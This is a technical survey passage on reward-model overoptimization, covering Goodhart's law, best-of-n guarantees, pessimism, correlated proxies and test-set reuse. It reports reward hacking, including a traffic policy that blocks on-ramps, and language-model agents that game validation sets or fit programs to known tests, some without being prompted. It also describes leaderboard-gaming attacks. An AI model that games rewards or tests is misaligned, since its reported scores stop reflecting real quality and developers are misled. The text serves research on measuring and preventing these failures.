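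Developers would most like to predict, from results on held-out pairs alone, how much optimization a reward model can withstand. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxy reward models with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They compared held-out loss with the gold score under best-of-1,000 sampling and found only "weak evidence" for this.

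Later studies give more reason for doubt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, and equally accurate models could lead to quite different policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared creative-writing judges that wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories with judges that gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained against the verdict-only judge reached the higher peak rating from a gold model. In a separate test, training against a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy worked better than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. A developer who picked the judge with the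 best held-out accuracy would therefore usually have picked the worse one for training. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them.

The held-out figures can all be correct, because they describe only pairs from the original distribution.

### Why ordinary noise cannot produce the decline

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection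 reaches a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher changes a student's grades. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

Regressional Goodhart has an exact formula in the simplest case. Let X be the gold score and Z an independent error, both normally distributed, and let the proxy score be X̂ = X + Z. Among outputs with proxy score x̂, the average gold score is

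E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the variation in proxy scores that comes from real differences in quality. Suppose X and Z both average zero and the error has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, so the fraction is 0.8. The expected gold score is then 2.4 for an output with a proxy score of 3, and 4 for one with a proxy score of 5. The proxy overstates quality by more as scores rise, but expected quality still increases. Since the fraction is always positive, this kind of noise can explain why the gold score lags behind the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls.

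Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in that data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. This explanation is an interpretation of the curves, and the experiments did not test it separately.

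Independent noise can produce a decline if its distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A very large score then most likely comes from one very large error and is almost no evidence of quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, the average quality of outputs above a score threshold falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can also make the measure and the goal negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options.

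Even then, errors that are independent of quality cannot push average quality below its starting level. Better and worse outputs have the same distribution of errors, so a better output clears any threshold at least as often as a worse one, and the outputs that clear it are at least as good on average as all outputs. Average quality can fall below its starting level only if the errors depend on quality, for example if the reward model overrates a particular kind of bad answer.

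Heavy tails do not seem to be the usual cause of the decline. Kwa and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 texts from a language model were close to normally distributed. They add that the theorems about thresholds assume errors are independent of quality, which is probably not true of real errors.

An imperfect proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true scores.

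### How much a set of comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, but found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

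They derive it from a simple model. There is a large pool of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each response is admissible with probability p. The developer chooses which M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy chooses among admissible responses blindly, so its average reward is μ. The optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes. Its gain Δ, the amount by which its average reward exceeds μ, satisfies

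Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The bound combines two separate limits. The limit from K follows from an inequality that holds for any distributions P and Q and any function f:

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^f].

To prove it, we subtract the KL divergence from both sides, so the left side becomes the average under P of log(e^f · Q/P). An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of e^f · Q/P under P is the average of e^f under Q.

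Now let P describe the optimized policy and Q the reference policy, and let f be t times the reward's excess over μ, for some positive number t. The reference policy chooses blindly, so its reward is normally distributed and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t, and the right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K). For K = 8 nats the limit is 4σ. Best-of-8,192 uses almost exactly 8 nats and would gain about 3.8σ with a perfect judge, so the limit is close to what a policy can achieve. Aouad and colleagues trace the √K dependence to a 2016 analysis of selection bias in data analysis by Russo and Zou.

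The limit from M starts with a count. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the expected reward of each of those remains μ. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, defined as the largest excess over μ among the compared responses that are admissible, or zero if none is above μ. Since e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × excess) over these responses, and there are at most 2pM of them on average, the average of e^(tZ) is at most

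1 + 2pM·e^(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms gives t·E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2. This is the earlier inequality with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same step gives E[Z] ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The argument holds regardless of label noise or how the reward model was trained.

A developer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair in a fixed group of about √(2M) responses to rank them, then picking the highest-ranked admissible one. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when the numbers are large.

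When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm, which means raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power. If 1,000 comparisons support a certain gain, twice that gain requires about a trillion. Allowing more KL divergence does not help, because beyond about log(pM) nats the comparisons contain nothing more to exploit.

The theorem predicts a plateau at that point, not a decline. Its proxy is the exact expected reward given the comparisons. Under any policy, the average score from such a proxy equals the average gold reward, so optimizing harder against it never lowers the gold reward. Trained reward models lack this property, and the theorem gives no estimate of how far the gold score falls when a developer optimizes too hard against one.

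### Testing the square-root law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on growing portions of this data, starting with 600 pairs. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

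For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M, so the returns to data clearly diminish. But a line in log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from the line in √(log M). Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 and is almost linear in log M. With larger proxies and noiseless labels, the tests did favour √(log M). The choice matters for extrapolation because a gain proportional to log M doubles when M is squared, while a gain proportional to √(log M) doubles only when M is raised to the fourth power. The fitted lines also have an intercept, so the fourth-power rule applies exactly only to the part of the gain above it.

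The law still held with a third of the labels flipped at random, though it fit slightly less closely. It also held when the study replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights a fixed pool of responses. The study did not train any policy against the proxies.

The theory is less closely connected to these results than the fits suggest. If p were 1, then for any M above about 1,500 the data would support more than the 8 nats that best-of-8,192 can reach, and the upper bound would stop growing. But the measured peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons, so either p is far below 1 or the trained proxies extract much less from their data than the theory allows. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and they do not estimate it. In their model, a comparison also gives no information about other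 responses, but the proxies were tested only on new prompts and responses. The evidence for the law in practice therefore comes mainly from the fitted curves.

### What a gold model cannot test

In both experiments, true quality is the score given by another reward model. Gao and colleagues regard this as their main limitation, because people's labels can also differ from what people want. A labeller may choose an answer that only appears to do what was asked, and replacing the labeller with a gold model removes this source of error from the experiment. The gold model also makes mistakes. In the riddle about holes and water, for example, it gave 0.55 to an answer about a pothole that damages passing vehicles, more than it gave to the sponge.

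A policy that leaves the proxy's training distribution may leave the gold model's as well. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but they had no such figure for stories written by the trained policies. In one setting, when the policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories from policies trained against the two kinds of judge and preferred the verdict-only policy's story in 42, which is too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking.

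Errors that the proxy and gold models share are harder to detect. The proxies learn from the gold model's labels, and in the study by Raychev and colleagues, both come from the same family of language models. If both overrate the same kind of output, a policy that produces more of it appears to improve, so the measured decline may start later than the real one. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

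Human labellers in the 2020 summarization experiment also saw quality rise and then fall, so the decline also occurs outside simulation. However, that result came from a single early reward model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

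## Best-of-n with a reward model that is accurate on average

The measured curves describe particular reward models, and the square-root law limits only how much optimization can gain, so a developer can't use either to work out how much it can lose. If tests on the reference policy's outputs show that a reward model's scores are close to true quality on average, how good is the output that best-of-n picks?

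*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes best-of-n for a single prompt. In the simplest version, each output has a true reward and a reward-model score, both between 0 and 1. The squared difference between them, averaged over the reference policy's outputs, is at most ε². If ε² is 0.0001, a typical score is off by about 0.01. The loss is the average true reward of some better policy, called the comparator, minus that of best-of-n.

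Best-of-n cannot match a comparator policy that often produces outputs the reference policy almost never produces. The coverage coefficient C measures this mismatch, and a low C means good coverage. It is the comparator's likelihood ratio to the reference policy, averaged over outputs drawn from the comparator. If 5% of the reference policy's solutions are correct, a comparator that produces only those, in the same proportions, has a ratio of 20 on each of them, so C is 20.

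Once n is large enough relative to C, the loss of best-of-n is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/n + √(nε²).

The first term covers the risk that the draws contain nothing as good as the comparator's outputs. Because the comparator's average ratio is C, at most a fraction C/B of its outputs have a ratio above B, and n draws can approximate the rest if B is somewhat smaller than n. The second term covers the reward model's mistakes and comes from the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as the chi-squared bound on false acceptances.

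Drawing more samples shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a loss of about (Cε²)^(1/3). No method that uses only samples and scores can guarantee a loss below ¼√(Cε²). If the reward model's error ε falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower limit also falls by a factor of 1,000, but the guarantee for best-of-n improves only by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of n closes this gap in general.

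### An overrated output that turns up once in n draws

If a reward model overrates an output by g, and that output has probability p, the error adds pg² to the model's mean squared error. A rare output can therefore be badly overrated while barely raising the average. If p is about 1/n, the output will probably appear among n draws, and g can be as large as about √(nε²), where ε² is the mean squared error.

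In the lower-bound example, the possible responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the reference policy gives response i probability 3/4^i. Let n = 4^k for a positive integer k, so that response k has probability 3/n. Its true reward is ½ − √(nε²/32) and its score is ½ + √(nε²/32). For all rarer responses, these two values are swapped. More common responses have true rewards slightly above their scores, by amounts that double from one response to the next. With ε² = 0.0001 and n = 1,024, k is 5 and the values are as follows.

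| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.502 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.503 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.513 | 0.487 |
| 5 | 0.29% | 0.443 | 0.557 |
| 6 and above | 0.10% in total | 0.557 | 0.443 |

The mean squared error is 0.00008, within the limit. Response 5 has the lowest true reward but the highest score, so best-of-n picks it whenever it appears. It appears among 1,024 draws with probability 1 − (1 − 3/1,024)^1,024, or 95%. The average true reward of best-of-1,024 is therefore about 0.446, less than the 0.502 of a single random draw. The comparator produces response 1 half the time, response 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, and averages 0.503. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least (1 − e^(−3))√(nε²/32), which is 0.054 here.

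For n = 65,536, the overrated response is number 8. It has a true reward of 0.05, a score of 0.95 and a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The mean squared error is still below 0.0001, but the loss is now at least 0.43.

The example changes with n, so it does not imply that the loss from a single reward model keeps growing as n increases. With the values in the table, drawing more than 1,024 responses only raises the chance of picking response 5 from 95% towards 100%. But a developer who knows only ε² can't tell which example applies, so the guarantee has to cover all of them.

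### Pessimism

The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to lower a policy's average score by as much as the reward model might be overrating it, a principle known as pessimism. With M again standing for the second moment of a policy's likelihood ratio, their method aims for the policy with the highest value of

average score − (β/2)(M − 1),

where β sets the strength of the chi-squared penalty.

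By Cauchy–Schwarz, a policy's average score exceeds its average true reward by at most √(Mε²), which is at most βM/2 + ε²/(2β) by the AM–GM inequality. The penalty cancels the part that grows with M, so the penalized score overstates the true reward by at most β/2 + ε²/(2β) for every policy, however far it has moved.

The comparator's penalized score is at least its true reward minus √(Cε²) and minus its own penalty, (β/2)(C − 1). The chosen policy's penalized score is at least as high as that. Putting the two facts together, the loss is at most

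√(Cε²) + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

With β = ε/√C, the three terms add up to 2√(Cε²), which is eight times the limit that no method can beat.

The best policy under this penalty multiplies each output's probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if that is negative, where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This multiplier rises only linearly with the score and can't exceed 1 + 1/β. To sample from this policy, the method draws n outputs, estimates λ from their scores, and accepts outputs at random with probabilities proportional to their multipliers.

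Best-of-n becomes a more extreme policy as n increases. In this method, β fixes the policy and extra draws only bring the sampler closer to it, so the guarantee does not weaken as n grows. In the example built for n = 65,536, C is about 3.7 and the recommended β is 0.005. The overrated response gets a ratio of 88, so the method returns it 0.4% of the time, compared with 95% for best-of-n. The exact policy's loss is at most 0.04.

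Performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall as n grows, but not below that level. Choosing the ideal β also requires knowing C and ε, which developers rarely know.

In experiments, whether pessimism helped depended on the reward model. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answered school mathematics problems, and a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters scored the answers. Best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while pessimism left it about the same. With a much larger reward model and answers from Mistral-7B, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 64% and pessimism raised it by 53%. Huang and colleagues reported results for the best β but did not tune n, which favoured pessimism in the comparison.

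They expected a small advantage on such tasks. When answers are either right or wrong, the natural comparator is the reference policy restricted to its correct answers, and its ratio is the same on all of them. If a comparator's largest ratio is no higher than its average, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is nearly optimal. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the degree of pessimism for each prompt. It stays close to best-of-n when very high scores are rare and becomes more cautious when many scores are near the maximum.

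### Win rate as the measure

Doubling all of a reward model's scores changes its squared error but not the output that best-of-n picks. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that squared error is therefore the wrong measure for best-of-n. They add that people usually report which of two outputs is better, not by how much, so a true numerical reward may not exist.

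They replace both measures with pairwise ones. The pairwise error η is how often the reward model ranks two reference outputs differently from the true reward. A policy's win rate is how often its output beats a fresh output from the reference policy. Ties count as half in both.

Under these measures, the loss of best-of-n is at most a constant times n·η·log(1/η), plus a term for outputs the draws may miss. With B = n/log(1/η), that term is the total amount by which the comparator's output probabilities exceed B times the reference probabilities, summed over the outputs where they do. The factor n comes from the cap on the likelihood ratio. Sriraman and Block prove that no method that uses only samples and scores can improve on this trade-off by more than a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal for win rate.

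Making n too large still does harm. Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's outputs are worse than all others but get the highest scores, and the reward model ranks everything else perfectly. Its pairwise error is only 0.2%. Best-of-32 wins 94% of comparisons with a fresh reference output, best-of-1,000 wins 37%, and best-of-10,000 wins fewer than 0.1% because it nearly always selects one of the bad outputs.

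Sriraman and Block remove this decline by returning a random output from the top 1/B of the draws, which is the quantilizer described earlier, applied to samples. Its loss is at most a constant times

Bη + (the comparator's excess above B) + 1/n,

so additional draws can only improve the guarantee. In the example, picking from the top 1/32 wins about 95% of comparisons however many outputs the developer draws. The developer still has to choose B, but the method needs no estimate of λ and no acceptance step.

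### What depends on the choice of measure

The two papers' conclusions about best-of-n differ but don't contradict each other. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower-bound examples concern rare outputs, and that misjudging these outputs greatly reduces reward but hardly affects win rate. This is true of a simpler example in the appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper, which has three outputs. One is common and worthless, one is excellent, and one is rare, fairly good and overrated. With ε² = 0.0001, n = 1,000 and an excellent output that the reference policy produces 1% of the time, picking the overrated output instead of the excellent one lowers true reward by 0.32. It lowers win rate by only half a percentage point, because both outputs beat the worthless one, which the reference policy produces nearly all the time.

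The explanation does not fit the example in the table, where best-of-1,024 would win only about 2% of comparisons. That example is excluded instead because the reward model ranks nearly every pair of different responses in the wrong order. Its pairwise error is 40%, about the maximum possible when the other 60% of pairs consist of the same response twice. Its squared error is tiny only because most of the true rewards are nearly equal.

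Each measure therefore excludes some reward models that the other accepts. A small pairwise error gives no bound on the loss in average reward if true rewards can be arbitrarily large. Chi-squared pessimism can do worse on win rate than picking from the top 1/B, by an arbitrarily large factor, because its weights depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Win rate seems the better measure for a writing assistant, where people choose between drafts. It is a poor measure for an agent that can delete a customer's data, because a disastrous action and a slightly clumsy one each count as one lost comparison.

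*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) does not assume a true score, because a group of people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no score can represent. Its method compares every pair among n draws and picks one at random, with probabilities chosen so that, by the judge's estimates, no other draw would beat the pick more than half the time. The guarantee is again the judge's error on reference outputs multiplied by a coverage coefficient, with a lower bound of the same form. Here the coefficient is the largest that any policy could have, one divided by the probability of the rarest possible output. For free text, it is so large that the guarantee is vacuous.

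### Correlated proxies in reinforcement learning

An agent that acts over many steps also influences which situations it meets next. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) extends the chi-squared idea to this case. It assumes only that the proxy reward, whether learned or written by hand, has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

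One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to shorten everyone's journeys. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when cars drive as humans do. A policy trained on the proxy learned to block the highway's on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, meaning the shares of time they spend in each combination of state and action. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

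(g − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r.

To see why, we can standardize both rewards and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the remainder's average under the new policy is at most √χ². So g is at most r times the true gain plus √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the bound.

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1.2, a divergence of 2.25 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. At a divergence of 4, the guaranteed gain is zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation and train against it. Their bound is

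rg − √((1 − r²)(χ² − g²)),

which gives 0.42 in the first case and also zero in the second. Both bounds become positive at exactly the same point, when g² exceeds (1 − r²)χ². The newer one therefore certifies larger improvements but never certifies one where the older bound fails to.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on the bound in five environments. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). Training on the proxy alone gave −599. Adding the usual KL penalty on the policy's choice of actions gave −73.4, no better than the reference policy, while the chi-squared penalty on occupancy gave −47.6. Training on the true reward gave −43.4.

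The penalty on actions did badly because giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the distribution of actions, yet over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so the only choice is between chi-squared and KL. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. The scores with a penalty all use the penalty strength that produced the highest true reward, but a developer could not measure true reward in practice.

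### Coverage and labels

None of these guarantees extends to outputs that the reference policy never produces. A reward model can be wrong about them by any amount without changing its squared error, its pairwise error or its correlation with the truth. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore restrict their theorem to policies that produce only outputs the reference policy sometimes produces. The error must also be estimated from labels on the reference policy's outputs. In the theorem on best-of-n, ε² refers to a single prompt, and the average error over many prompts can be small even if the error on one of them is much larger.

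Outputs that the reference policy produces very rarely are almost as hard to cover. Suppose it writes a correct proof once in a million attempts. A policy that writes only those proofs has a C of one million, and keeping the pessimistic bound of 2√(Cε²) below 0.1 requires an ε² below 2.5 in a billion. If the reward model scores every proof 0 or 1, ε² is its error rate on the reference policy's proofs. By the rule for held-out tests, certifying a rate that low would require the reward model to score about 1.2 billion labelled proofs without a mistake.

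## A test set consulted many times

Dividing the allowed failure probability among several judges is valid only if the developer lists them in advance. In practice, developers test a judge, change it based on the result and test it again on the same examples. After 20 pass-or-fail results, this process could lead to any of about a million different judges, and the failure probability has to be divided among all of them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of this problem, now called adaptive data analysis.

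### A high score from coin tosses

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how to climb a leaderboard without any skill. A developer of judges could use the same attack on a test set of 4,000 solutions with hidden labels. The developer submits 1,000 judges that toss a coin for every verdict, and learns the accuracy of each. About 500 score above 50%. The developer then submits a final judge that gives each solution the majority verdict of those 500.

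The accuracy of a coin-tossing judge on n solutions has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.79 percentage points here. The judges that beat 50% do so by 0.63 points on average, so each gives the right verdict on a given test solution with probability 50.63%. Among 500 votes, right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 6.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4. The majority is therefore right about 61% of the time on the test set, but only half the time on new solutions.

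With k coin-tossing judges, the last judge beats chance by about 0.23√(k/n), as long as k is well below n. With 4,000, it scores 71%. A correction for 1,001 judges listed in advance would allow for an error of only 3.6 points, a third of the attack's gain with 1,000 coin-tossing judges. The last judge could not have been on such a list, because its verdicts depend on the earlier scores.

The same thing can happen to an honest analyst. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who builds a classifier from 10,000 attributes, none of which is related to the labels. The analyst keeps attributes that correlate with the label in both the training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples, then combines the best 500. Because the holdout set had helped to choose the attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on it, although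 its true accuracy was 50%.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst can study the training set freely but can query the holdout set only through Thresholdout. A query is any function that gives each example a value between 0 and 1, such as 1 if a judge marks the example correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The analyst wants to know the function's average over the whole population.

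1. It computes the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.01, plus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that replacing any one holdout example barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. A classifier built from these answers can't depend much on individual holdout examples, so it does about as well on new examples from the same population as on the holdout set. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, n, provided that fewer than about n² of them overfit the training set, since each one that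 does uses up part of the budget.

In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 4 points of the truth, but with much less noise than the theorem requires. With the theorem's constants, answering 1,000 queries to within 5 points at 95% confidence requires about 7 million holdout examples for each unit of a small budget. Dwork and colleagues say these values are not meant for direct use.

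### The Ladder

A leaderboard only needs to track the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for this purpose. It compares each new score with the current record. If the new score is better by more than a fixed step η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old record, so the participant learns only that the submission did not beat the record by more than η.

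Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the record can improve at most about 1/η times. The full history of feedback is therefore short, because it consists only of the rounds in which the record changed and the new values. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories and apply the union bound to every submission they could lead to. With a suitable η, the error after k submissions is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while a leaderboard that publishes every score can have an error of order √(k/n). The Ladder gives the coin-tossing attack little feedback because only about seven of 1,000 random judges would set a new record, even with no minimum step.

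The guarantee covers one participant with one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if a participant holds M accounts, the test set must be about M times as large to give the same guarantee.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, calculate error margins for a stricter version that returns only one bit, indicating whether the submission beat the record. They allow 50 submissions and seven records on 5,000 test examples. The first submission always sets a record, and its score is within 2.4 points of the truth. The other six records could fall in any of the remaining 49 rounds, which gives about 14 million possible histories. Covering all of them widens the margin for the seventh record to only 4.7 points, because the margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number. All seven margins hold simultaneously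 with 95% confidence.

### Limits on accurate answers

Neither method answers every query accurately, and there is a computational reason for this. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no efficient algorithm with n examples can accurately answer about n³ queries if each may depend on earlier answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to order n². Efficient algorithms that add noise can answer nearly that many, so little room for improvement remains. Both results assume, as does much of cryptography, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

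The proof constructs an analyst who knows the population and tries to identify which members are in the sample. Each query gives every member a value, encrypted so that the answering algorithm can read only the values of members in its sample. To be accurate, its answers have to depend on those values. Over many queries, the analyst uses the answers to work out who is in the sample, with a method first developed to trace pirated films to the customers who leaked them. The analyst then asks a query on which the sample differs sharply from the population.

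The Ladder avoids this limit because it reports only records, and Thresholdout because it gives new information only when a query overfits.

### How much information an optimizer receives

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the damage by how much the choice of what to report depends on chance variation in the data. When someone picks one of many measured averages, the pick overstates its true value, on average, by at most

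σ√(2I/n).

Here n is the number of examples. σ measures the spread of a single example's score and is at most ½ for right-or-wrong scores. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the measured averages, which is how much knowing the averages reduces uncertainty about the choice. The proof uses the same inequality as the square-root law for reward gains.

If the developer chooses a judge before seeing any data, I and the bias are both zero. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good and unrelated judges, I is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. On 4,000 examples, the bound is then 2.9 percentage points, and the actual bias is about 2.6.

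Russo and Zou also prove that information from successive answers adds up, so a developer can set a limit on the total. A pass-or-fail answer carries at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. The coin-tossing attack needs only one such answer per judge, on whether the judge scored above 50%. A thousand answers carry at most 693 nats, which allows a bias of up to 29 points, and the attack produces a bias of 11 points. An answer that is "no" 99% of the time carries at most 0.056 nats on average, so a thousand of them allow a bias of at most 8.4 points.

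The bound holds for any optimizer, whether a person or a training algorithm, that has access to the test data only through these answers. It limits only the average bias, so the bias in a single run can exceed it. Adding noise to the answers also helps. For normally distributed averages, Russo and Zou show that the right amount of noise keeps the error after k queries to order k^(1/4)/√n, whereas without noise it can reach order √(k/n).

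### What happened to benchmarks in practice

By 2019, researchers had spent about a decade tuning image classifiers on the test images of two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every classifier they tested was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

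The later models lost less accuracy than the earlier ones. Overfitting would have had the opposite effect, because the later models came after the most tuning. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, and the rankings barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, ImageNet accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

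Blum and Hardt had suggested that reusing a test set might do so little harm because researchers who react only to clear improvements over the previous best are in effect following the Ladder algorithm.

Language models that do research behave similarly under ordinary conditions. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, one of which was to train a reward model on human preferences. The agents checked their progress on the same validation set up to several hundred times, but their scores on it stayed close to their scores on unseen data. They did as well or slightly better when the only feedback was whether they had beaten the record. In a separate test, the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their validation result was more than 10% better than their result on unseen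 data. Models may overfit without such instructions. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that language models searching for better programs fitted the programs to the known test configurations without being prompted to cheat.

Leaderboards for language models often report many scores, which weakens the Ladder's protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards whose users weight several criteria as they like. A submission that sets no overall record may still set one under some weighting, so many more submissions reveal something about the test set. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test set size grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is of order log k, it grows with √k.

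They then attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission sent every prompt to one of two models at random, and a final submission combined the successful ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard published each submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task, the final submission wrongly took first place in 88% to 100% of trials. When the leaderboard published only new overall records, this happened in 0.8% to 76% of trials. The attacks used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. For agents that improve themselves, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes releasing only accept-or-reject decisions and dividing the allowed error among all possible histories of decisions.

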